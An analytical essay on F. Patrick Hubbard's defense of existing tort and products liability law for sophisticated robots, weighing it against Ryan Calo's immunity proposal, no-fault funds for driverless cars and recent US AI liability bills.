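# F. Patrick Hubbard's critique of proposals to change liability rules for robots

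## Hubbard's article and the liability system it defends

F. Patrick Hubbard is an American legal scholar who joined the law faculty of the University of South Carolina in 1973 and taught torts and products liability there. In 2014 he published a long article in the *Florida Law Review* on who should pay when a robot injures someone and whether the existing rules needed replacing.

Those rules come mostly from tort law, under which a person who wrongfully injures another must pay compensation, and from products liability, which makes sellers pay for injuries caused by defective products. By the early 2010s several scholars doubted that these rules would suit driverless cars and other autonomous machines. Some wanted to shield robot makers from lawsuits. Others wanted makers or a special fund to pay injured people without proof that anyone had been careless. There were also calls for national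 rules for autonomous vehicles that would override state tort law. In *Sophisticated Robots*, Hubbard (2015) rejected all these proposals, arguing that existing law already struck a fair and efficient balance between safety and innovation and that its critics had not shown otherwise. (The journal issue is dated September 2014 but went online in May 2015, so both years are in use.)

Hubbard used "sophisticated robots" to mean large, mobile machines with much more autonomy, intelligence and connectivity than the robots of 2014. Size and mobility mattered to him because they make a machine able to hurt people, which a robot vacuum cleaner rarely can. He considered only physical injury and the effect of liability on the firms that design, make and sell robots.

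### From conference paper to book chapter

Hubbard first submitted the argument to We Robot, a conference on robotics and law at the University of Miami in April 2012. The philosopher Samir Chopra presented the paper for him and commented on it. According to Chopra (2012), in *We Robot 2012*, Hubbard claimed that robots with "emergent behavior", meaning unpredictable behavior that a machine has in effect learned, would bring changes in tort doctrine. According to notes the law professor Josh Blackman took at the session, design errors fall under a cost-benefit test, coding errors fall under strict liability (which does not require proof of carelessness), and injured people might ask legislatures to ease their burden of proof.

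The published article is more conservative on each point. Hubbard wrote that current doctrine can handle emergent behavior. The injured person must bring an expert to show that the design was defective and caused the injury, and loses without one. He thought victims were unlikely to win any change in the burden of proof. He also preferred to treat coding mistakes as design errors, partly because a flowchart is much less specific than a blueprint and the same code runs in every unit sold. He therefore seems to have moved toward existing law between 2012 and 2014, though the evidence for his earlier position is second-hand and brief. The article still leaves room for smaller changes, such as a duty to train buyers or offer them software updates.

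A further version appeared under a new title, "Allocating the Risk of Physical Injury from 'Sophisticated Robots'", as a chapter of *Robot Law*, a collection that Ryan Calo, A. Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr launched in March 2016. Hubbard does not seem to have changed his mind. In April 2016 he gave a computing seminar at his own university, and the posted abstract (University of South Carolina, 2016) repeats the 2014 abstract almost word for word, including the conclusion. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Hubbard, 2018) lists no later work on robots, and his 2018 publications deal with car crashes and privacy.

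Others in the book did not share Hubbard's confidence. In the launch notice in *Monthly Archives* (2016), Kerr describes challenges from robots that law is "currently ill-equipped to address". Curtis Karnow ends the chapter after Hubbard's by speculating on how traditional tort law may come to apply to the actions of robotic intelligence, which implies that it did not yet apply.

### How the system works

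Hubbard divides American safety law into regulation and tort law. Under regulation, legislatures and agencies decide what is safe enough and punish violations. Under tort law, courts make wrongdoers compensate their victims afterward, and the prospect of paying gives private firms a reason to take care. Someone who drives twenty miles an hour over the limit and hits nobody may get a ticket but owes nothing in tort, because there is no harm to repair. Tort law rests on corrective justice, the principle that a wrongdoer must repair the harm done to the victim. The purpose of insurance, by contrast, is to spread losses regardless of who caused them.

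Safety regulation also affects liability cases. A product that violates a government safety standard is generally considered defective, while compliance is only evidence that the design was reasonable. Hubbard notes, however, that a plaintiff has a very hard time convincing a jury that a compliant product is defective.

Contract law is part of this liability system. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that virtually every state has adopted, a merchant implicitly promises that goods are fit for their ordinary purposes, which means reasonably safe where people may get hurt. Sellers can sometimes disclaim this promise, but that seldom protects them from liability for physical injuries, because tort law applies to those regardless of the contract and sets basically the same safety standard. Contract law still governs purely financial loss, such as the price of a robot that stops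 working. Bystanders have no chance to bargain over the terms of the sale.

The central idea in tort is negligence, and Hubbard puts the test in algebra. Let AC stand for accident costs, the foreseeable injuries from some course of conduct. Let SC stand for safety costs, the price of feasible measures that would prevent them. If

AC > SC

and the actor chooses to risk AC rather than pay SC, the actor is negligent. Both quantities belong to the moment of decision, so a court should ignore dangers that nobody could have foreseen at that time and devices that nobody could have built. Hubbard admits that "reasonably foreseen" and "reasonably feasible" are extremely vague.

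For a product, the plaintiff must show that a defect caused the injury, and the law recognizes three kinds:

- **Design.** A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have prevented injuries that cost more than the alternative itself. The cost of the alternative includes any loss of usefulness and any new dangers it would bring.
- **Warnings and instructions.** The same comparison applies. A paring knife needs no warning that it is sharp, and too many warnings on a product lead users to stop reading them.
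- **Manufacturing.** Here the maker's own specification replaces the comparison. If the blueprint calls for four bolts and one unit leaves the factory with three, that unit is defective, however good the factory's quality control was.

The rule on manufacturing imposes strict liability. Hubbard accepts it as fair because consumers can reasonably expect a product to match its specification, and makers can spread the cost of an injury better than victims can. Strict liability also applies to dealers, so a retailer who had no part in designing a defective car must still pay for the injuries the car causes, which helps the victim find a solvent defendant. Hubbard had argued in 1978 that people's reasonable expectations compete with efficiency and can justify liability without fault, so he does not approach the cost-benefit test believing that only efficiency matters.

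An invented example shows how the test divides losses. A carmaker builds 100,000 cars and could fit each one with a $200 sensor that detects pedestrians at night, for a total safety cost of $20 million. Suppose the maker could foresee that the sensor would prevent five injuries over the life of the fleet, each costing $5 million. AC is then $25 million, which exceeds SC, so leaving the sensor out is a design defect. The maker owes the five victims $25 million, which is $5 million more than the sensors would have cost. If the sensor would prevent only three such injuries, AC is $15 million, there is no defect, and the victims bear the loss. At four injuries, the two costs are equal and the maker still owes nothing.

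The three victims in the second case are hurt just as badly as the five in the first. Hubbard acknowledges that the rule puts the costs of efficient injuries on innocent victims, and he says this is part of the reason courts make exceptions in favor of strict liability.

The alternative in the comparison can be another automated system. A maker therefore cannot escape liability by proving that its automated car is safer overall than a human-driven car if a better automated system was affordable and would have prevented the injury. Hubbard argues that makers of safety systems would otherwise have no incentive to improve them.

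The incentive depends on victims suing, and many will not. Design cases generally need expert witnesses and can take years, and plaintiffs' lawyers, who earn nothing unless they win or settle, take only cases with large damages. If the $25 million in the example consisted of 2,500 injuries at $10,000 each, the design would be just as defective, but hardly any of the victims would find a lawyer, and a maker that left out the sensor would keep most of its $20 million. Hubbard describes this filter himself and treats it as something fault-based law has always had. It still seriously weakens the claim of efficiency, because makers have the right incentive only if they expect to pay close to the whole of AC. Learning machines would weaken the claim further, since it is harder to prove what went wrong inside them.

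### The record of lawsuits

Hubbard's evidence that this system leaves room for innovation is mainly historical. Elevators and escalators are in wide use despite decades of litigation, some of it successful. People have sued over vending machines that tipped over or served dangerously hot soup. Between 1.2 and 1.5 million industrial robots were in use worldwide at the end of 2012. Workers injured by these robots usually cannot sue their employers, because workers' compensation is their only remedy, so they have sued the manufacturers instead and have generally lost.

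Hubbard concludes that tort litigation has had little negative effect on innovation in robotic cars. Drivers have sued over cruise control, with mixed results. In 2010 South Carolina's highest court reversed a jury verdict against Ford, partly because the trial judge had admitted testimony from an unqualified expert. In 2013 a Florida appeals court upheld a verdict in Ford's favor. In 2014 Toyota recalled 1.9 million vehicles over a programming error. Carmakers kept adding automation throughout this period.

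Hubbard's most detailed case is the da Vinci surgical system, which surgeons operate from a console. By October 2013 its maker, Intuitive Surgical, had faced about fifty products liability suits. At least one ended in a settlement for an undisclosed amount. In another, the court held that the duty to instruct users could include a duty to train them, and the company then won the jury trial. The Food and Drug Administration had also announced an examination of robotic surgery, a shareholder suit accused the company of concealing problems, and the president of the American gynecologists' association questioned whether a machine costing more than $1.7 million demonstrably benefited patients. Intuitive remained successful. Hubbard sees this as the liability system working as it should, because critics and plaintiffs put pressure on the company while it continues to sell and improve its product.

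All this is good evidence against the claim that ordinary liability makes robotics unworkable, but it does not show how much innovation there would have been under other rules. A robot that a firm abandoned for fear of lawsuits leaves no court record or sales figures, so a list of machines that survived litigation will always look reassuring. A better test would compare similar products under different rules, or one industry before and after a change in the law. Empirical studies of liability and innovation try to make such comparisons, while Hubbard offers a list of cases.

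The sample is also a problem, because none of these machines has the autonomy that defines a sophisticated robot. Factory robots mostly work behind barriers or stop when a person comes near, and Hubbard himself suggests that this may partly explain why the suits against their makers failed. Cruise control leaves a driver in charge. The da Vinci system copies the surgeon's hand movements and makes no decisions, and Intuitive says that it is not robotic surgery in the strict sense. Fear of liability may even have been one reason for the barriers, in which case the record reflects a drawback of liability that Hubbard does not count. He comes close to the point early in the article, where he asks whether such cautious designs deprive society of too many benefits.

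Hubbard also concedes two points that somewhat weaken his case. The first is that insurance for a new kind of robot may be hard to get, very expensive, or both, because insurers use past claims to set premiums and a new kind of robot has none. The second is that courts might class the use of some experimental robots as an "abnormally dangerous activity", like blasting, which brings strict liability, and uncertainty about this could inhibit innovation.

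### Two objections to the reformers

Hubbard divides the proposals for fundamental change into two groups. The first focuses on victims and would spread the cost of injuries through no-fault schemes, which pay injured people regardless of who was at fault, or through strict liability for manufacturers. The second focuses on innovation and would reduce what manufacturers have to pay. It includes immunity, such as Calo's plan for robots that run other people's software, and preemption, in which federal law displaces state tort law. Hubbard makes the same two objections to both groups.

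Hubbard first says that the reformers take a problem for granted, with little or no argument. Those who favor compensation assume that liability law can and should work as insurance, with manufacturers adding the cost of injuries to the price of the robot. Those who favor protecting manufacturers assume that lawsuits hold back innovation, or rely on extreme examples. He criticizes a 2013 paper by Stephen Wu on risk management for robot companies, which draws on fictional robots that arrest people before they commit a crime and on a $125 million punitive award over the Ford Pinto. He also criticizes a 2012 article on autonomous vehicles by Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor. He reads them as saying that a product with a net safety benefit should bring no liability, even where making it safer would be cost-effective.

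His other objection is that the reformers either describe their alternative too vaguely for anyone to judge what balance it would strike, or abandon balance entirely. He calls the plans for a no-fault car fund "so incomplete that they cannot be evaluated" and concludes that nobody should implement them. He similarly worries that writing specific regulations for general-purpose robots too early might arbitrarily limit innovation.

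The demand for detail seems fair, and a reformer can meet it by stating which accidents a fund would cover and who would pay into it. But Hubbard does not hold existing law to the same standard, though its rules for sophisticated robots are also partly undeveloped. He writes that it is virtually impossible to do more than guess whether a judge would treat the use of such a robot as abnormally dangerous.

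Hubbard's charge that the reformers assume a problem depends on placing the burden of proof on them. That is a reasonable default when a working system is at stake, but it supports only the conclusion that they have not made their case. His charge that they abandon balance will persuade readers who already accept that the right balance comes from comparing AC with SC. Someone who wants the three victims in the sensor example to receive their $15 million may understand that comparison and still object to its result for the victims.

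Hubbard concludes that the legal system has so far balanced safety against innovation in robots fairly and efficiently, and that it "will continue to provide" such a balance. He bases the claim about the past on lawsuits over elevators, factory robots, cars and da Vinci systems, but the claim about the future is a forecast about machines that nobody had yet built. White and Baum (2017), in *Liability Law for Present and Future Robotics Technology*, agree that liability law can handle current and near-future robots, but think it could have difficulty with advanced ones that merit legal personhood or pose a risk of global catastrophe. Hubbard had considered personhood, though he thought robots with human capacities were unlikely in the near future. If one ever appeared, he wrote, the legal system would have to decide whether anyone could own it, and a robot that owned itself should be liable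 for its own torts.

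## Immunity for makers of robots that users can modify

One of the reformers Hubbard criticized was Ryan Calo, a legal scholar then at Stanford. In *Open Robotics*, Calo (2011) proposed that Congress protect makers of personal robots that users can modify from lawsuits over what customers do with them. By personal robots, he meant machines for home, service or business use. He worried that fear of lawsuits would lead firms to build robots that users can't modify.

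Calo calls a robot closed if it has a set function, runs only its maker's software and has a body that its owner cannot alter. His usual example is the Roomba vacuum cleaner. An open robot has no set function, runs other people's software and has a modular body that owners can change or extend. His example is the e-puck, a Swiss robot for education and research. He uses "open robotic platform" to mean the basic machine, to which other people add programs and equipment.

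### How lawsuits could favor closed robots

Calo argues that the personal computer succeeded partly because outsiders could write programs for it, and he expects open robots to improve quickly for the same reason. Closed robots would develop more slowly, as a series of single-purpose appliances, and no independent market for robot software could emerge.

Computer makers had a legal advantage that robot makers will lack. Some commentators once expected courts to hold software companies strictly liable, but courts instead applied the economic loss doctrine, which leaves purely financial losses to contract law, and enforced contracts in which sellers promised buyers very little. For example, nobody can sue Microsoft because Word froze and a term paper disappeared. The doctrine does not cover physical injury, however, and suits went ahead over radiation machines, a car's fuel system and faulty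 navigational charts that led to a fatal plane crash. Each of those products had one known task, whereas an open robot could hurt someone while running software its maker never saw to do a job its maker never imagined.

Calo thinks this would leave the maker badly exposed to liability. The maker cannot warn of dangers from programs that nobody has yet written. The law generally excuses harm that nobody could foresee, but this may not protect the maker, because a defendant need only have foreseen the general type of accident to be liable, and some states shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer. It is also extremely hard to find out whether the hardware, the operating system or one of several applications caused an accident.

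The maker of an open robot would also lose its usual defenses. Some Roomba owners modified the machine to reenact the video game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road. If their robot had caused a crash, the manufacturer could have blamed the modification. A maker that invites people to modify its robot cannot easily call any use improper.

Early buyers are likely to include elderly and disabled people, who would make sympathetic plaintiffs, and the makers will probably have enough money to be worth suing. Calo predicts that one or more prominent cases could lead nearly every serious firm to adopt closed designs, though he acknowledges that there had not yet been a test case on an injury from a general-purpose robot when he wrote.

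### What the immunity would cover

Calo would bar injured people from suing the maker if the injury resulted from any of the following:

- the use to which the owner chose to put the robot, "no matter how tame or mundane"
- third-party software that the owner chose to run
- the owner's decision to add or change hardware

If an owner installed someone else's yard-work program and the robot broke a neighbor's fence, neither the owner nor the neighbor could sue the robot's maker. The immunity would also cover unlawful uses, such as setting a robot to attack intruders. Distributors would be immune too, but software companies would not, because a program usually has a particular purpose and its developer is better placed to foresee what could go wrong.

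People could still sue the maker if an unmodified robot was running the maker's own software, or if negligent design of the platform alone caused the harm. Calo rejected blanket immunity because it would remove an incentive to make robots safe and protect careless designers. He suggested that Congress revisit the immunity if personal robots flourished.

The boundaries of this plan are unclear. An owner who tells an unmodified robot to cook dinner has chosen its use, so the first item on the list would seem to bar a suit that Calo elsewhere says should be possible. Calo also gives two rules for doubtful cases. He first writes that the immunity applies only where the owner, outside software or a modification was clearly responsible, which would let a doubtful case proceed. He then describes a presumption against suit unless the plaintiff can show that the problem was clearly related to the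 platform's design, which would block one. Calo argues that the cause of an accident will be extremely hard to find, so doubtful cases could be very common, and the second rule could make his selective immunity nearly total.

Calo had two existing laws in mind. A 2005 act protects gun makers and dealers from most suits over what other people do with guns. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Neither fits robots very well. The stated purpose of the gun law is to stop suits over criminal or unlawful misuse, while Calo would also bar suits over ordinary uses. Section 230 deals with speech, while Calo thinks robots need special treatment because they can physically injure people.

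Calo expected some liability to fall on owners. Because many of them could not afford to pay, he proposed that the law encourage or require them to carry insurance. The amount would depend on the robot's mobility, strength and autonomy, and on how the owner planned to use it. A robot that patrols a parking lot would need much more coverage than one that keeps someone company. Calo admitted that an owner might buy minimal coverage and later add dangerous hardware without telling the insurer.

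### Hubbard's objections

Hubbard replies that protecting sellers may do little for innovation, because someone still has to pay for accidents. If buyers pay, either directly or through insurance, they will count the expense as part of the cost of owning a robot, and demand will fall.

This is a good argument against expecting immunity to make robots cheaper overall. Buyers pay the expected cost of accidents either way, through the robot's price if the maker is liable or through insurance premiums if they are. But Calo's plan might divide the cost better. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 identical open robots. Nine hundred buyers want company, and their robots cause injuries averaging $20 per robot over its life. The other hundred use theirs as guards, and the average is $1,000. A maker liable for the total of $118,000 would add $118 to every price. With accurate insurance, and ignoring overhead,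 the first group would pay $20 each and the second $1,000. Owners would then have a reason to consider how dangerous their use of the robot is. This benefit depends on insurers knowing how people use their robots, which Calo concedes is a weakness of the plan.

Hubbard adds that if buyers are immune too, victims will have to bear the costs of defective robots while sellers and owners enjoy the benefits. Calo does not propose immunity for buyers. He thinks seeing victims go uncompensated could discourage people from using open robots as much as the threat of lawsuits could. Even so, the insurance he proposes may not cover every victim. Ordinary liability insurance pays only when the insured person is legally responsible for harm to someone else. The neighbor with the broken fence might therefore get nothing if the robot's owner was careful, and an owner injured by their own robot cannot claim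 on their liability policy. Calo wants early victims to receive compensation, but he does not say whether his insurance would pay in such cases.

Hubbard also observes that total or near-total immunities generally come with safety regulation and at least partial compensation from another source. He says proposals to protect robot makers generally fail to address the need for either. His footnote for this criticism cites only Marchant and Lindor's article on autonomous vehicles, and an earlier footnote mentions Calo's idea of owner insurance, so Hubbard does not directly accuse Calo of ignoring compensation. The criticism about regulation does apply to Calo, who proposes no safety rules to replace the lawsuits he would bar. Calo hopes instead that industry standards will emerge, as they eventually did for factory robots.

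Hubbard also objects that Calo's immunity may stifle some of the innovation it is meant to promote, because a law that favors one approach to building robots puts firms that pursue other approaches at a disadvantage. The immunity covers only open platforms, and Calo leaves their exact definition for future work. A firm with an essentially closed robot might add a token way to install outside programs just to qualify.

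Calo could answer that existing law already favors closed robots, because only their makers can easily plead misuse or modification. That reply is fair if the extra liability is arbitrary, but if open robots do cause more injuries, their makers should face higher costs under the cost-benefit test. Calo's best response is in a footnote, which borrows Hamdani's argument about internet providers. A provider that is liable for its users' misconduct will restrict them too much, because it pays for the harm but does not receive the full value of what they do. A robot maker would similarly have too little reason to permit unusual uses that are valuable to the owner. This argument deserved more space, since it explains why liability could give the wrong incentive even if courts never made a mistake.

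Finally, Hubbard predicts that legislation would be hard to pass. Competitors would complain of unfair advantage, unions might object to machines that replace workers, and consumer groups and plaintiffs' lawyers would speak up for victims. Congress had, however, protected websites and gun makers from liability. The prediction also has little bearing on whether the immunity would be a good idea.

### Evidence on liability and innovation

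Hubbard's list of machines that survived litigation does not test Calo's theory. Calo agrees that industrial robots have flourished without immunity, but he attributes this to their being closed, which makes the arguments for and against liability fairly straightforward. He puts surgical robots in the same category. Elevators and cruise control also have set functions. Lawsuits could therefore have discouraged firms from building open machines without harming any of the machines on Hubbard's list.

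Hubbard judges the harm from lawsuits by who won and whether the product survived, while Calo thinks that defending a suit can be damaging even when the defendant would win. Calo says the gun industry had this problem before 2005. A company as successful as the maker of the da Vinci surgical system can afford fifty lawsuits, but a start-up with one prototype probably cannot.

Calo's best historical evidence comes from small aircraft. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 restricted lawsuits against an industry that he describes as facing bankruptcy. He cites a 2009 law review note in which Scott David Smith found a significant turnaround afterward. The Act generally bars suits over planes and parts more than eighteen years old, so makers remained liable for newer ones, and Calo is wrong to describe it as eighteen years of immunity.

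This before-and-after comparison suggests that liability can seriously shrink an industry, but it is weaker evidence about innovation. The American economy was growing strongly in the late 1990s, which would have helped sales of small planes under any liability rule, and higher sales don't necessarily mean better designs. The Act also gave no protection during a plane's first eighteen years, when a new design would face most of its lawsuits. If the industry did recover because of the Act, protection from claims over old planes was enough. That would support a narrow limit on liability, though a different one from Calo's.

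He makes a similar argument about Section 230, noting that American companies came to dominate the internet after the United States became the first country to adopt such a rule. But the United States already led in computers and had invented the internet.

It is also unclear how much an immunity would reduce safety. Calo cites a 2010 article by A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who doubted that product liability makes widely sold products much safer, because regulation and the market already push makers to take care. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky criticized the empirical basis for this view in the same year. Even if Polinsky and Shavell were right, their conclusion would apply less to a new kind of robot with few buyers, no established reputation and little regulation.

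The evidence available to Calo and Hubbard does not settle their dispute. Hubbard can reasonably argue that Congress should wait for proof of a problem before granting immunity. But at least for open robots, the evidence does not support his stronger claim that liability has not unduly hindered innovation. Calo objects to waiting because investors may already have moved to closed designs or to other countries by the time a bad case arrives.

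### Bills to limit or extend developers' liability

Congress has since considered similar questions about AI, mostly for software. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act. It would protect an AI developer from civil liability when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the developer's product to serve a client and the product makes an error.

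To receive this immunity, the developer would have to publish two documents before release: a model card, which describes the system's training data, testing and limitations, and a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape its behavior. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals about known ways the product fails. A developer that did not update these documents within thirty days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure would lose its immunity for harm that the delay caused. The immunity would not cover fraud or reckless or willful misconduct. Otherwise, the bill would override claims under state law.

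These conditions partly meet Hubbard's demand for safety rules alongside immunity. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) calls this approach the "carrot", because developers receive immunity in exchange for measures such as disclosure and outside audits. Calo asked for nothing in exchange, but the immunity he proposed is narrower in one respect, because victims could still sue over a negligently designed platform. The RISE Act's immunity would cover ordinary negligence in the product itself, since the bill's definition of an error includes false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm.

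In her office's announcement, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis said that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" and that professionals would still have a duty to check the AI's output. A patient could still sue a careless doctor. But if the doctor took every reasonable precaution and the AI still made a harmful error, the patient might have nobody to sue. The bill's wording might even cover an AI-guided surgical robot, since an error can be an action as well as advice.

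The RISE Act was meant to take effect on December 1, 2025, but it had not been enacted by then. The bill tracker PolicySoup, in *RISE Act of 2025*, lists it as in the Senate Commerce Committee. A selective list of federal AI bills from the law firm Steptoe (2026), updated on August 3, 2026, includes only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which does not address immunity for developers. An Illinois bill filed in February 2026, *SB3444*, would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms" if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

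Other legislators want to make it easier to sue developers. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it would apply products liability to AI systems and let private individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue developers on grounds such as defective design and failure to warn. The law firm Leake & Andersson notes in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* that the act would displace state law only where the two conflict. The bill's text includes AI that is part of other hardware, so it would cover robots. It would probably change the law less for robots than for chatbots, because robots are plainly products already. The AI LEAD Act was also not on Steptoe's list of enacted laws in August 2026.

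In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that takes up the same theme, with separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, the draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. Section 230 is one of the two laws that Calo wanted to imitate.

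A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would treat the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models) as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model. Because the alteration must be unforeseeable, this exception would barely help the maker of an open platform, who expects people to alter it. But Calo's plan would protect the maker if an alteration caused the injury, even if the alteration was foreseeable.

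The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, may go furthest. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If victims did not have to prove fault, this would go well beyond the products liability rules that Hubbard defends. The bill would also regulate AI companies directly by putting government evaluators inside them. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described the proposal as a floor on which states could build stronger protections. The sponsors released the text on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It was still a discussion draft that week, and Maloy was its only Republican backer.

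## No-fault funds and strict liability for driverless car injuries

Hubbard also rejected proposals meant to help victims. In 2013, two law review articles argued for compensating people injured by driverless cars without requiring proof that the car was defective. Kevin Funkhouser proposed a compensation fund, and Jeffrey Gurney proposed strict liability for manufacturers.

Funkhouser's *Paving the Road Ahead* (2013) proposes a fund for crash victims modeled on the American vaccine injury program. Carmakers would finance the fund and receive immunity from lawsuits in exchange. Congress created the vaccine program in 1986 because it feared that lawsuits would drive vaccine makers out of business, and the program has paid out billions of dollars. Claimants file against the Department of Health and Human Services instead of the manufacturer, and a special office within the Court of Federal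 Claims decides their cases (The Truth About Cars, *Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Could Be Modeled After Vaccines*, 2017).

In a vaccine case, the hard question is usually whether the vaccine caused the illness, and the government publishes a table of injuries it presumes vaccines cause. After a crash, it is usually clear which car hit the victim, and the hard question is which crashes the fund should pay for. Congress created the vaccine program in response to a crisis in vaccine supply, whereas Hubbard saw no sign in 2014 that fear of liability was making carmakers reluctant to automate.

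Gurney (2013), in *Sue My Car Not Me*, applied products liability law to four hypothetical people in the driver's seat: one distracted, one with diminished capabilities, one disabled and one attentive. He concluded that existing law would not assign responsibility properly. He worried mainly about the cost to victims, who would need expert witnesses to show what was wrong with the car. He wanted manufacturers to be strictly liable for injuries caused by fully autonomous cars, with some adjustment for the circumstances of the person in charge.

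### Proving what went wrong

Hubbard largely accepts that proof will be difficult, partly because of emergent behavior and partly because cars that exchange signals with each other and with the road may fail together. He writes that these features "may raise virtually insurmountable proof problems" about both defect and causation. If the company that assembled the car has gone bankrupt, the victim must also work out whether a supplier's component was defective or the assembler integrated it badly.

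Once engineers find a software error, they can often fix it cheaply, and the corrected code looks like the reasonable alternative design that a plaintiff has to produce. But Hubbard points out that a car may contain more than 100 million lines of code, so an error that is obvious at trial may have been very hard to find before the sale. He thinks the manufacturer should have a defense if it can show that a reasonable programmer would have missed the error. However, he expects a robotic car's memory to provide even more evidence about a crash than the event data recorders in current cars.

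Hubbard responds to the remaining difficulty by saying that plaintiffs who cannot prove a defect and its effect will lose, as they have for centuries. In response to Gurney, he argues that some claims have always cost too much to bring, and that Gurney needs more support for the claim that costs will be prohibitive for a technology that does not yet exist.

This answer is unfair to many victims because automation changes the kind of claim they have to bring. Suppose a car runs a red light and breaks a pedestrian's wrist, causing $15,000 of losses. If a person was driving, a jury can judge the driving without an expert, and the driver's insurer will probably settle. If the car was driving itself, the pedestrian may need an engineer whose fee exceeds the claim. Hubbard predicts this shift and acknowledges that some victims could be worse off, even where the car was defective. The pedestrian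 would therefore lose a remedy that exists today, and that loss is not justified by the fact that plaintiffs have long lost cases for lack of proof.

The red-light case may be easier than it looks, because American courts sometimes let a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed, without expert testimony about the exact error. But in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, Abraham and Rabin (2018) doubt that this inference would generally help when a child runs into the road or a cyclist swerves without warning. A court would then need technical evidence to decide whether an engineer could reasonably have built a car that would react in time. Abraham and Rabin also expect the search for a reasonable alternative design to become less meaningful as carmakers adopt similar software, revise it continually through machine learning and protect it as a trade secret.

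### Hubbard's objections

Hubbard says that anyone proposing a fund must first define what it covers. They must decide whether it would pay for crashes caused by bad weather, poor maintenance or human error, or only for those in which the automated system was at fault. They must also decide whether it would compensate pain and suffering, or a spouse's loss of companionship. The fund's designers would also have to set the level of benefits, coordinate them with workers' compensation and social security, and decide who would run the fund.

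Hubbard similarly argues that if strict liability means courts stop comparing accident costs with safety costs, they need another test for which injuries the seller must pay for. He cites as a warning Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. Adopted in 1964, Section 402A made sellers liable for any product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, but did not clearly define that phrase. Courts spent decades working out what it meant and mostly returned to a cost-benefit test for designs and warnings, which the Institute adopted in its next *Restatement*.

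The history of Section 402A is a good argument against strict liability that still depends on an undefined defect, but a weaker one against a rule that requires only that the car's operation caused the injury. Workers' compensation has long used a test of this type, covering injuries that arise out of and in the course of employment. Courts still disagree about borderline cases, but they can decide them without determining how a machine should have been designed.

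Hubbard objects to that broader rule because making sellers pay for all driverless car accidents would probably hinder innovation severely, especially while people still drive many of the other cars. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that moving liability from drivers to manufacturers may have little effect on innovation, because cars would cost more but liability insurance would cost less. The same reasoning applies at least partly to strict liability. The net increase in cost would come from injuries that nobody has to pay for now and from crashes that were another driver's fault.

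Supporters of a fund often argue that it would encourage innovation. Brookings' *Navigating the future*, for example, predicts that uncertainty over liability will deter manufacturers, particularly small ones, and may lead insurers to refuse coverage. In response to such proposals, Johnson (2021) argues in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles* that the expected flood of lawsuits does not justify replacing state tort claims with a federal fund. Hubbard's complaint that reformers assume a problem therefore still applies to the argument about innovation. It has less force against the argument that claims are hard to prove, since he describes that difficulty himself.

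If society wants to spread the losses, Hubbard prefers first-party insurance, which pays for the insured person's own injuries. It needs no test of wrongdoing and costs less to run than a liability system. Existing no-fault car insurance generally lets victims sue the manufacturer over a defect, so similar insurance for driverless cars could pay victims of unavoidable accidents while keeping manufacturers' incentive to fix defects. This answers the fairness problem better than Hubbard's reply to Gurney does.

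Hubbard doubts that a national no-fault fund would be easy to adopt. States regulate car insurance and would probably resist a national scheme, while plaintiffs' lawyers would defend the fault system, from which they earn fees. Manufacturers might object to a scheme that left them open to lawsuits. Because the fund would cover every injury, it could also cost more than liability insurance unless benefits were very low and administrative savings very high.

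### Abraham and Rabin's fund

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, two American tort scholars, provide much of the detail that Hubbard found missing. (Their draft lists him among scholars who envisioned liability without a defect, but the pages it cites are the ones in which he criticizes the idea.) Under their plan, which they call manufacturer enterprise responsibility, Congress would levy assessments on makers of highly automated vehicles to finance a national fund. These are vehicles that need no human to take over, at least within the conditions they are designed for. Abraham and Rabin answer most of Hubbard's questions directly:

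- **Accidents.** The fund pays for bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of the vehicle, whether or not it was defective. It does not pay for injuries caused by the owner's own negligence, such as failing to install updates, but the fund has to prove that negligence.
- **People.** Occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and other bystanders qualify. A pedestrian who steps directly in front of a car might not, because the injury would not arise from the car's operation.
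- **Benefits.** Victims receive medical costs and lost wages up to set limits, plus scheduled amounts for substantial pain and suffering. Property damage is left to ordinary property insurance.
- **Lawsuits.** The fund is the only remedy for the injuries it covers, so victims cannot sue over an alleged defect.

The plan would start only when highly automated vehicles made up 25 percent of all registered vehicles, and ordinary tort law would apply until then. The delay partly addresses Hubbard's concern about roads full of human drivers, but three-quarters of vehicles could still be conventional when the fund opened. If two-car crashes paired vehicles at random, about 38 percent would then involve one automated and one conventional vehicle, and only about 6 percent would involve two automated ones. The rules for mixed crashes would therefore matter much more at first than the rules for crashes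 between automated vehicles.

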